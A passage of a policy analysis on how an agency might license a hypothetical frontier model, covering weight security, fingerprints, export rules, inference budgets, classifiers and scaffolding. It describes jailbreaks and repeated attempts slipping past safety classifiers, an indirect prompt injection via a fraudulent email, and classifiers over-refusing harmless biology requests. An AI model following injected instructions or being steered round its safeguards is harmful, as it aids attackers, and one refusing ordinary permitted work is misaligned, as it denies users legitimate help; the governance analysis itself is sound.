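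The argument that releasing weights helps defenders is strong for hacking, where a defender who finds a flaw can fix it. It is much weaker for chemical and biological weapons, because telling everyone how to make a weapon doesn't produce a defense against it. A company can also give defenders access to a model without releasing its weights, as Anthropic did with Mythos. But this leaves out people the company didn't think to include, such as a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used software package.

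So an agency can do more than allow or forbid publication. It could let Northgate give the weights to vetted organisations, as a tiered scheme would. It could also impose a delay, during which software suppliers use Heron through an API to find and fix flaws in their products. Three months of repairs might make publication considerably safer if Heron's main danger is hacking, but if the danger is that it could help someone make a nerve agent, publication will be about as dangerous after the delay as it is today.

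Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the voluntary review the White House set up under its June 2026 order apparently leaves out open-weight models, and suggests that the administration may want more American ones. Leaving them out may be sensible industrial policy, but it means that the government gives the least scrutiny to open-weight releases, the only kind that nobody can reverse.

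### Test access and deposit

The alternative to testing Heron's weights inside Northgate's own facility is deposit, in which Northgate hands over a copy for the evaluator to keep.

Deposit lets the evaluator retest Heron if somebody discovers a better way to draw out hidden abilities next year, even if Northgate has since withdrawn the model or gone bankrupt. It also prevents Northgate from substituting a less dangerous model for the second round of tests. But the evaluator's copy is another target for thieves, and a small public body may find SL4 much harder to afford than Northgate does. A regulator that required strong security from Northgate but kept a copy in an ordinary government data centre would make theft easier.

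As a compromise, Northgate could keep a sealed copy of the weights in its own vault and give the agency only the file's fingerprint. It would have to preserve the copy for several years after the last sale.

### Fingerprints and slot machines

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method always produces 256 bits, whatever the file's size. Anyone who runs the method on the same file gets the same code. Changing a single weight gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches the original code. The code also reveals essentially nothing about Heron's weights, so the agency could store it with little risk.

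Gambling regulators have long relied on this idea. A laboratory tests a slot machine's software and records the software's signature before the machine reaches a casino. An inspector can later calculate the signature of the software installed at the casino and compare the two. If they differ, the inspector knows the machine isn't running the approved program, without needing to understand the program.

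The system depends on honest inspectors. In the 1990s the authorities caught Ronald Harris, a programmer at Nevada's Gaming Control Board, rigging slot machines that the board was supposed to protect. An AI agency would have to guard its list of approved fingerprints and the tools that check them, including from its own staff.

Heron is also harder to inspect than a slot machine. A casino inspector can physically examine the machine a customer is using, but Heron's customers reach it over the internet, and Northgate might run it on thousands of servers. The company could show an inspector the approved file on one server while serving a different file from the rest. Surprise visits would help, as would requiring each server to calculate the weights' fingerprint whenever it loads them and record it in a log that staff can't edit.

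One approved model may also need several fingerprints. Companies often round a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, which changes nearly every number in the file. Northgate would have to register each rounded version, and the agency would have to confirm that the rounding hadn't changed anything important.

### When a changed model needs new approval

Suppose Northgate fine-tunes Heron on 5,000 examples of polite customer service in Portuguese. Heron is probably exactly as dangerous as it was before. If an engineer instead fine-tunes Heron on 5,000 examples of it obeying harmful requests, it might help anybody who asks. The fingerprint changes completely in both cases, so the agency can't tell from it which one happened.

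A licensing regime needs a rule for when a change to a model's weights is large enough to require a new application, but every obvious rule has a loophole.

| A new application is needed when | How the rule fails |
|---|---|
| The fingerprint changes | Northgate has to wait for permission to repair a security flaw, and trivial updates swamp the agency |
| Fine-tuning exceeds a set share of the original computation | A small amount of fine-tuning can remove safeguards |
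| A test score rises by a set margin | The agency misses dangers that it doesn't test for, and many small rises can add up |
| The change affects safety | Northgate decides which changes those are |

The AI Diffusion Rule stopped certain data-centre operators from training controlled models outside a group of favoured countries, but let them fine-tune such models there using up to 25% of the original training computation. That limit governed where companies could do the work. If an agency adopted the same figure for the second rule, to decide when a model needs retesting, almost no fine-tuning would trigger a retest. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own filtered models using under 0.06% of the original training data, so somebody could do more than 400 times as much fine-tuning and stay within the limit.

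The third rule works better if the agency compares each version with the last one it approved. If it instead compares each version with the previous version and allows a rise of two points, Northgate could gain 20 points in ten updates without ever applying.

A workable system would probably combine these rules. Northgate would report every new fingerprint and run a standard set of automated tests, and would apply again only if the results differed too much from the approved version's. The agency could also approve some changes in advance. The FDA already does this for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a plan for future modifications with its original application, and needn't apply again for changes that follow the plan. Northgate's plan might cover new languages and security fixes but exclude any training on chemistry.

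Versions that customers fine-tune are a separate problem. When a bank fine-tunes Heron through Northgate's API, the altered weights stay on Northgate's servers, and the company can run the same tests on them. After an open release, the bank can fine-tune its own copy without anyone else knowing. Chae and colleagues found that model documentation rarely gives a standard account of which earlier models shaped a new one, including models whose answers were used as training data. An agency could require anyone who publishes a version of Heron to name it as the source. Honest developers would comply, which would help companies choosing a model, but someone who had removed the safeguards would be unlikely to do so.

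### Chips that run only approved weights

Hardware could enforce some of these rules. Petrie and colleagues, whose proposal for monitored chips also covers training, suggest that a chip could encrypt a model's weights before exporting them, so that only specified chips could decrypt them. Those chips could also block the model from running without its safeguards. A thief who copied the two-terabyte file would be unable to read it. A hospital abroad could run Heron privately on its own premises without being able to extract the weights or pass them on.

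This kind of lock protects a model whose owner wants it protected. A chip that runs only approved weights sounds similar but is a far more drastic proposal. A list of forbidden fingerprints would not work, because changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. The chip would need a list of permitted ones, so a student who trained a small model for a class project would have to register it before running it. Exempting small jobs would remove that burden, but it would also let small dangerous models run without approval.

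Neither lock is ready to deploy. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) include "model locking" among the controls they want for a global pause on large training runs, but concede that not all of these controls are ready, particularly those that need new hardware. Even with new chips, companies could go on running unencrypted weights for years on the chips they already own.

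Whoever controls the locks would have a great deal of power. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip might stop working unless its owner installed an update every three months or so. An authority could use the updates to fix security holes and change the rules, but it could also shut down other people's computers by withholding an update. Foreign customers are already nervous about this kind of control. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that President Macron warned the G7 summit in June 2026 about the damage if America could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. Petrie and colleagues would let several states share control of the rules, which might reassure France but would make urgent changes slower.

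### The export control of January 2025

The United States has tried once to write a licensing rule specifically for weights. The AI Diffusion Rule added the weights of advanced closed models to the export-control list. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) explains that the rule applied to models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations and required a licence to send their weights to any other country, unless an exception applied.

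Officials would normally have approved exports to 18 allied countries and territories and refused them elsewhere. American and allied companies could still keep weights in many other countries if the facility met the security conditions described above. The rule also applied to weights that foreign companies had trained abroad on controlled chips, expressly including fine-tuned or compressed versions of those models.

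The rule had two large exemptions. One was for published weights, and the rule's security annex added that nothing in it should prevent the "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". The other was for any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. Northgate would therefore have needed a licence to send Heron's weights to a partner's server in Kenya, but could have posted them without one on a public website, from which the partner and anyone in China could have downloaded them.

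The exemption for published models makes sense because few companies that have spent heavily on a secret model would publish it just to avoid licensing, and the department was mainly worried about theft and diversion. The second exemption also makes sense, because guarding a model closely achieves little if people can download a better one. But the rule could keep dangerous abilities out of circulation only as long as the leading companies did not want to publish their models.

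The rule was never tested in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies were due to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. BIS, the bureau that had written the rule, now said that it would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

The rule legally survived that announcement, although people often date the rescission to it. A year later, Congress's audit office, the GAO, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still in effect, and that the promise not to enforce it was also a rule that the department had to submit to Congress. The formal rescission came on 19 November 2026, when a new regulation on chips removed the entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim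 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). Holland & Knight add that the same regulation removed the claim over foreign-trained weights and the programme for approved data centres.

### Models that anyone can already download

An American licence can't stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights, so the licence's value depends partly on how good those weights are. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in May 2026, and in July it judged GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model about six months older, as National Law Review reports. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compares Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with the best closed models on public sale and puts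 the gap on general benchmarks at about three months as of 3 December.

These estimates come from different tests, so the trend may be less steep than it looks. The gap also varies by ability. In October Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months for cybersecurity, and Moonshot had deliberately left hacking material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training.

If an agency refused to let Northgate publish Heron because of its hacking ability, criminals might have to wait about half a year for a foreign equivalent. In 2024 NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, recommended that the government encourage or require audits of certain closed models, partly because their capabilities are a good guide to what open models will be able to do later. Heron's test results could therefore give hospitals a warning even if the licence did nothing to stop the foreign model.

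The short gap also creates a problem for a law that copied the AI Diffusion Rule's exemption for models weaker than the best open model. If the law measured power by general benchmarks, Heron might become exempt three months after its launch, while it was still much better at hacking than any open model. The agency should compare models on each danger separately.

Congress could require a licence from anyone who offers a model commercially in the United States, including an American cloud company that hosts the Chinese model Kimi. This would affect a lot of business. In mid-2026, Chinese models accounted for roughly 61% of the text processed on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. But a licence requirement wouldn't affect a criminal who downloads the weights. A deal with one or two Chinese companies wouldn't be enough either, since Stanford HAI describes a wide range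 of organisations in China building open-weight models, with government support.

If strict limits kept American developers from publishing competitive weights, more of the world's researchers and start-ups would build on Chinese models, which an American agency has no power to inspect before release. Alibaba's Qwen models are already the basis for about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face.

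### What the law would allow

If Congress gave an agency power over weights, the security requirements would be the safest legally. They govern how Northgate stores a file and don't restrict speech, so the agency would mainly have to justify choosing SL4 over SL3. Requirements for test access and fingerprints should also survive a legal challenge if the law protects Northgate's trade secrets. Nobody yet sells locked chips that can do the job, so requiring them would be premature, and a court could well find the requirement arbitrary.

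Northgate would be most likely to sue over a ban on publication. If a court treated the weights as speech, Northgate's lawyers would point out that the government exempted publication from its own rule in 2025. A court would probably uphold a temporary limit on publishing a model that is much better at hacking than any downloadable one. It would probably strike down a permanent ban on publishing any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, because that figure is a poor guide to danger.

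## Requirements on inference algorithms and run-time safeguards

If Northgate keeps Heron's weights private and sells access through an API, it still has to choose how to run them, and that choice partly determines what Heron can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which a human expert would need about 20 hours to take over. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed the attack with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. An agency that tested Heron with 10 million tokens might conclude it was harmless, while a customer who paid for 40 million could use the same weights to break in.

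Safeguards can matter just as much, as they did for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model. If a licence covered only Heron's weights, Northgate could still change much of what makes Heron safe or dangerous.

### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

The simplest way to improve Heron's results is to let it reason for longer. It can then work through intermediate steps, check them, and start again when an approach fails. On a job that takes hours, the record of its work eventually becomes too long for Heron to read at once, so the software replaces the older part with a summary.

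Northgate can also run Heron several times on the same problem. The attempts differ because the inference algorithm picks each fragment of text partly at random. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a 5% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success is about 64% in 20 attempts and 95% in 59.

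Real attempts are rarely independent. An average of 5% could mean that Heron always solves one problem in 20 and never solves the other 19, so repeated attempts would not help. Against a real network, a failed attempt may also alert the defenders. But success rates for some attacks are already far above 5%. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts. At that rate, five independent attempts would succeed at least once 83% of the time.

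Generating twenty answers to a question is useful only if there is a way to pick out the right one. The inference algorithm can take the most common answer, use another model to grade them all, or test each one. Testing works very well for hacking, because the attacker either gets in or doesn't, but instructions for making a nerve agent are harder to check.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this kind of feedback helps. Models answered the same question repeatedly, and any right answer counted as a success. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, repetition raised the success rate by 25 percentage points when the software showed the model whether each answer was correct, and by only 9 when it didn't.

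### What more spending buys

In 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. *Position*, a June 2026 paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives this example and argues that such gains weaken any approval based mainly on tests before release.

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, tested the effect more systematically. They took six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026, gave each the same simple software, and ran every task five times with feedback and five without. They compared results at the usual token budget with those at a much larger one.

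| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

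The mathematics figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems, but the differences between subjects are large. A budget more than 600 times larger barely improved results on medical questions, where a model has no way to check its work.

Hacking is at the other extreme. McFadyen and colleagues also used AISI's data on 71 short hacking tasks, where all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI estimates that with 2.5 million tokens, the best models have an 80% success rate on hacking tasks that take a person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, it estimates that they have the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours.

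These budgets are inexpensive. An average run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10 in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study by AISI and the security company Irregular. AISI's hardest network, Zero Energy, took OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a median of 73.1 million tokens, 15.4 hours and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). That test had no human defenders, and a setup error gave the model a better starting position than AISI intended. But AISI also thought a larger budget or better software might improve the result.

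Run-time computation can't entirely replace training. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a developer who cuts training computation by a factor of 10 needs about 25 times as much computation at run time to make up for it. In MIRI's data, performance stopped improving beyond a certain number of tokens, and models with more training did better at every level of run-time computation.

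### A budget in the licence

A test result should state the inference budget used, just as a finding that a drug is safe should state the dose. Heron's licence would have to state how many tokens the testers allowed for each task, how many attempts Heron had, and whether it received feedback on which attempts had failed. The licence would bar Northgate from offering a larger budget without first repeating the tests.

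The agency also has to decide how large a token budget to use in testing. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by raising the budget until a model stops solving new tasks. This works if the success rate levels off, but in the study with Irregular, each doubling of the budget raised it by roughly the same amount. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, which is about 5 points per doubling. At that rate, the next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens, and the 5 after that another 100 million.

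*Position* describes a more practical standard, based on what somebody with given resources could get out of the model in a given time. Suppose the agency is worried about a criminal group with $10,000. At the median cost of the Zero Energy test, the group could pay for 59 runs. If each run independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 95%. An agency that saw Heron succeed in only 1 of 20 runs, or 5%, should therefore treat the ability as real.

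*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined 20 ways of governing models at run time and found that the major providers already record each customer's tokens, including those used for reasoning, and limit how fast customers can use them. Defining a single task is much harder than counting tokens. Northgate sees a stream of requests, and a customer's software can split an attack into thousands of short requests or run 20 attempts side by side. A limit on the length of each answer would miss this, so the cap has to apply to the total tokens a customer uses over a day or a month.

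With a cap of a million tokens a day, the median Zero Energy run would take 73 days. But a software company might legitimately use that many tokens in a few minutes. A low cap is therefore practical only for customers Northgate knows nothing about, and such a customer could get around it by opening 73 accounts.

The agency would also need to choose the cap's unit carefully. A cap in dollars would allow more computation as prices fell, and a cap in tokens would not count computation that produces no text, such as the recurrent depth that OpenAI reportedly used in Astra. The agency could count arithmetic operations instead, though Northgate's customers would find them harder to understand than tokens.

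Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, raises a more basic objection to counting run-time computation towards a threshold. Training thresholds separate models that could be dangerous from models that couldn't. If a threshold included run-time computation, the same model could fall above or below it depending on how people used it. That is a good reason not to use run-time computation to decide who must apply for a licence. It is a weaker objection to making limits on run-time computation a licence condition, because a company that sells API access can control how much computation its customers use.

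### Fable 5's classifiers

Budgets do little to stop Heron from answering requests that it can answer in one try. Developers rely on classifiers for these requests, and Fable 5 is the best documented example of this.

According to Anthropic's help pages, classifiers check every request to Fable for offensive hacking, such as building malware, and for a large share of work in virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design. When a classifier flags a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to a less capable Opus model. This is less restrictive than a refusal, since a student who asks about viruses still gets an answer.

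Many requests are ambiguous. For example, defenders and attackers both look for flaws in software. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block ambiguous requests, along with a band of probably harmless requests that it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier should then reach only requests in that margin. Anthropic classed the jailbreak behind the June recall as one of this kind, and reports that its new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

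That figure is good, but it covers only one known technique, so a regulator can infer little from it about the next one. Classifiers are also vulnerable to repeated attempts. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic adds that an answer that gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. A user who triggers the classifier 99 times should also attract attention, which would require Northgate to monitor accounts as well as individual requests.

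The fallback model needs checking too. Under the new classifier, Fable passed blocked requests of this kind to Opus 4.8, which had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own tests. Unless safeguards stopped Opus from answering, the user could have got much the same help from the weaker model. Heron's licence should name the fallback model, and Northgate should have to show that the fallback can't do what the classifier is meant to prevent.

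Safeguards that refuse borderline requests to leave a safety margin also refuse some harmless ones. Independent testers gave Fable GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable's score fell from 93% to 56%, and its rank from second to 94th, when the testers counted refusals as failures.

Fable's safeguards affected biologists most. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked, because it believed Fable could significantly help somebody make a biological weapon, and because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that retraining the classifier in August reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing. By the company's later standard, it could have allowed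 most of the biology requests it blocked at launch. Even after the change, Anthropic did not consider Fable usable for professional biology research.

### Why a licence needs two error rates

A classifier can miss a dangerous request (a false negative) or block a harmless one (a false positive). A licence would need to limit both, because Northgate could meet a limit on false negatives alone by blocking all biology requests, or a limit on false positives alone by switching the classifier off.

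Even a good classifier blocks mostly harmless requests, because dangerous ones are rare. Suppose Heron receives 10 million requests a day and 1,000 of them seek help with a weapon. A classifier that catches 99% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would stop 990 dangerous requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% would spare about 90,000 harmless requests a day, while raising the catch rate to 99.5% would stop five more dangerous ones.

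The agency should measure misses and false alarms differently. Ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous requests to reveal the misses, so the agency would have to hire skilled attackers and record how long they took to get through and how much harmful material they obtained. To measure false alarms, it needs a sample of real requests and people who can judge them. It should also set a separate limit on false alarms for each subject. With refusals counted as failures, Fable still scored 75% overall on the group of tests that included GPQA Diamond, so the average hid much of the damage that refusals did to its science scores.

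Northgate could produce some of these figures automatically. According to Anthropic's guide for developers, a blocked request to Fable returns a code with a category such as "cyber", so a company can count its blocks by subject. But somebody still has to read a sample of the blocked requests to find out how many were blocked by mistake, and the answer depends on what counts as harmful. Anthropic trains its biology classifier from written rules, which it revised with advice from outside experts. An agency could review such rules and leave the engineering to the company. It would make sense to let Northgate tighten a classifier immediately and explain afterwards, but to require a new test before it loosened one.

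### Identity checks, logs and staged access

Caps and classifiers work better when Northgate knows who its customers are. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist might send the same question, and no classifier can tell from the text alone which of them sent it.

Developers already vary access by customer. In May 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Cyber only to security professionals, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, citing The Guardian, reports that the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has stricter limits than the one AISI tested, and that users need separate verification for its cybersecurity functions. Anthropic's verification programme gives life scientists more permissive biology safeguards.

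A licence could turn these practices into stages. Anyone could use Heron with a low cap and a broad classifier. A business that proved its identity would get a much higher cap. A hospital laboratory or security team that passed a closer check would also get a narrower classifier, but only for its own field. Northgate could begin with the vetted customers and add the others as error rates became available.

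Ordinary account checks would not be enough for this. Ansari found that providers can trace requests to an account, but that does not tell them who is behind it, as Anthropic's trouble with nationality checks in June illustrated. A thief can also steal a vetted customer's password. Even the most trusted users should therefore have a cap, and Northgate should investigate sudden changes in what they ask for.

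Logs let investigators work out what happened. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and some customers can arrange for it to keep nothing. Google keeps its logs for 90 days, or 60 for certain sensitive models. If the police took four months to trace an attack to Heron, logs kept for any of these periods would be gone. But keeping everybody's conversations for a year would seriously invade their privacy and create an obvious target for hackers. Northgate could keep token counts, account details and classifier alerts for a year, and delete the text of ordinary conversations after a month.

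An inspector also has to confirm that Northgate runs the approved settings. Some chips can sign a statement of which software they ran, but Ansari found that none of the four providers studied offered this to their API customers, and expected it to take two or three years. None of the 20 methods in that study was adequate against a provider with the resources of a hostile state, but they would work much better on a company that mostly wants to comply.

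### After the weights are public

Almost all these conditions stop working once Northgate publishes the weights or someone steals them. Whoever runs a copy can leave out the classifier, set the budget and decide how many attempts to make. There are no accounts to check, and no logs unless the user keeps them. An American cloud company that hosts Heron could still identify its customers and limit their use, but a criminal with suitable chips wouldn't need a cloud company.

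Ord expected the need for heavy run-time spending to make open-weight models less dangerous, because users would have to pay for it themselves. That was reasonable in early 2025, but a price of $168 for breaking into a hardened network suggests that cost won't deter many serious attackers. AISI found in 2026 that recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed ones released four to seven months earlier. It thinks open-weight models may match the Zero Energy results in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. Run-time conditions on closed models could therefore give defenders some months to prepare.

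Before it approves publication of Heron's weights, the agency should test the model at the largest budget a well-funded attacker could afford.

### Caps, forbidden subjects and viewpoints

A cap on use is easier to defend in court than a list of forbidden subjects. The cap applies equally whether Heron is writing a sonnet or a computer virus, so a court would probably treat it as content-neutral. The agency would then have to show that the cap was not much lower than safety required. Measurements of Heron's ability at different budgets are good evidence of this. If Heron's answers are speech, a list of subjects would face strict scrutiny, and only narrow entries would have a good chance of surviving.

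Identity checks fall somewhere in between. Requiring everyone to prove who they are before asking Heron anything would look uncomfortably like the rule in *Lamont*, which made people ask the post office for communist mail. A check that applied only to very large budgets or hacking tools would be much safer legally.

The greater danger is that officials would use a safety condition to impose a viewpoint. Once Northgate has a classifier on every conversation, a few new sentences in the classifier's rules could make it block criticism of the government or one side of an argument about immigration. An official might not need a formal order, since a company waiting for a licence has good reason to accept a suggestion. If the fallback were silent, users would get a slightly worse answer and might never find out why.

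Congress could make this harder by limiting compulsory classifiers to a short list of physical and cyber harms, and by requiring Northgate to publish the blocked categories and tell users whenever a classifier fires. An agency could use even a token cap politically, by allowing a friendly company 100 million tokens per customer and a critic 10 million. The agency should therefore publish its formula for setting caps from test results and apply it to every company.

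## Requirements on scaffolding

With every cap and classifier in place, Heron still only takes in text and returns text. Its customers need scaffolding to make it do anything else.

### From answers to actions

Suppose a bank asks Heron why a payment to a supplier failed. Without scaffolding, Heron can only suggest things to check. So the bank's programmers write software that connects Heron to the bank's computers and tells it which tools it may request, such as a search of the accounts inbox, a query to the payments database, or a payment. Heron replies with a line of text requesting a query. The software runs the query, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to Heron.

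The result shows that the payment bounced because the account number was wrong. Heron requests an email search, finds a different number, and has the software correct the record and pay again. These repeated steps make Heron an agent. Memory lets Heron work for longer, because the software can save its notes during the two days the supplier takes to reply. Permissions determine how much Heron can do. If the software's password only lets it read the database, Heron can diagnose the problem but a member of staff has to fix it.

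In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, and the agent follows them. For example, a fraudster might send an email with a new account number. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from other software.

### One model in different scaffolds

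ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that players must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model's results in two scaffolds. ARC's standard scaffold let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other used OpenAI's features to retain the model's private reasoning between moves and to compress long histories. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard scaffold and 99.9% in OpenAI's, and the 99.9% run cost about $7,000 less. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in OpenAI's scaffold.

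OpenAI had already found the likely reason with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the standard scaffold discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each turn. Fixing both problems raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

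In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks such as browsing the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 was right 56% of the time in a simple loop and 84% in a scaffold that divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer. Those figures exclude attempts affected by a software fault, and counting those attempts as failures shrinks the gap from 28 points to 14. The simple loop also had different tools, so the division of work may not explain the whole gap. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolding, but Opus had the largest gap of any model on the harder tasks when the affected attempts were excluded.

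The best scaffold for one model can be the worst for another. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 39 tasks that involved rerunning the code behind scientific papers. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of them in OpenAI's Codex but only 51.3% in a scaffold called CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all of them in CORE-Agent but 92.3% in Anthropic's Claude Code. An agency that tested GPT-5.4 only in CORE-Agent would have badly underestimated it.

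Other comparisons found much smaller effects. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither product clearly beat METR's own general-purpose scaffolds on long tasks. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, the choice of scaffold changed coding success by at most 8 points, though it changed the tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40. Perhaps all these scaffolds already gave the models what they needed, whereas ARC's kept them from seeing their earlier reasoning. If so, scaffolding matters most when the tester has left out something important, and an agency may not know what its own scaffold lacks.

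The evidence on hacking is the most worrying for a licensing agency. In *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), the consulting firm Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a live test network without supporting software. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with a score of 13, against 80 for the leader, Claude Mythos. With an attack scaffold that provided tools, memory and feedback, Sonnet rivalled Mythos. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* points out that Booz Allen was launching a product to defend against such attacks at the same time. But Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* describes a similar result from Niels Provos, who used a scaffold and commercially available models to replicate findings from models like Mythos.

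In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed scaffolding, tool use and other improvements made after training. For each, they estimated how much extra training computation would have produced the same gain in test scores. Most matched more than a fivefold increase. With a fivefold increase, a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations could perform on some tests like one trained with 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, which is above the common licensing threshold.

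### What changes after approval

Suppose the agency tests Heron in the best scaffold it has and grants a licence in March. In April a start-up publishes a better scaffold. The fingerprint of Heron's weights hasn't changed, so Northgate has nothing to report, but Heron can now do things it couldn't do in the tests.

Outside developers have already achieved gains like this. NVIDIA built an agent system that raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30% to 100%. Software can also improve scaffolds automatically. *AutoSaddler* (2026) describes a program that revises a scaffold using records of an agent's attempts. The program raised one agent's score from 53% to 62% and another's from 40% to 50% without changing the model.

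A scaffold can also be easy to write. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% on a software-engineering test in a scaffold of about 100 lines of Python, and 77.6% in a far more elaborate one. An agency can't expect to know about every short program someone might write for Heron.

### Approving the model, the combination or the user

The agency could approve the model alone and leave a safety margin for better scaffolds. If it considered a score of 50% on a hacking test too dangerous, it might refuse any model that scored above 30% in its own scaffold. Under the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, developers must similarly set a margin that reflects gaps in their tests, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code*. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* adds that they should consider other software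 that people might foreseeably integrate the model into.

It is hard to say how large the margin should be. Ten points would cover the gains from *AutoSaddler*, and 28 would cover Starace's largest gap. A margin large enough to cover Sonnet 5's improvement at hacking would rule out almost every useful model.

A better approach is to test Heron in several scaffolds and count a task as solved if Heron solves it in any of them. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 82.1% of the tasks set by Nadgir and colleagues in each of two scaffolds, but the tasks it solved differed between the two. It solved every task in at least one of the three scaffolds they tried. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) also recommends judging a model in several scaffolds, because on some benchmarks changing the scaffold can change which model looks best. The agency could pay outside teams to build the most dangerous scaffold they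 can in a month, and then apply a smaller margin to the result.

Some of those scaffolds would work only on the task they were built for. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% in a familiar game with a handmade scaffold and 0% in an unfamiliar one. This is a good reason to doubt the model's general intelligence, but it is less reassuring about hacking. Many organisations run the same software, so an attacker may only need a scaffold that works against one common system.

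Alternatively, the agency could approve named combinations, such as Heron in version 4 of Northgate's coding agent. This would make the tests more realistic. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* observes that an assembled system earned Astra's 99.9% score, while the product on sale is a model. Approving combinations would suit Northgate's own agents and a few especially dangerous uses, such as operating a power station. It would not work for everyone. If 1,000 businesses built agents on Heron and changed them monthly, the agency would receive 12,000 applications a year for one model.

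A law could instead regulate whoever runs the agent. The bank chooses its agent's permissions and knows which accounts it can reach. Booz Allen similarly argues that organisations can govern an agent's tools, permissions and autonomy even when they can't change the model. Banks and hospitals also already have regulators. But the bank doesn't know Heron's weaknesses as well as Northgate does, so Northgate would have to share its test results. A duty on users also does little to stop criminals.

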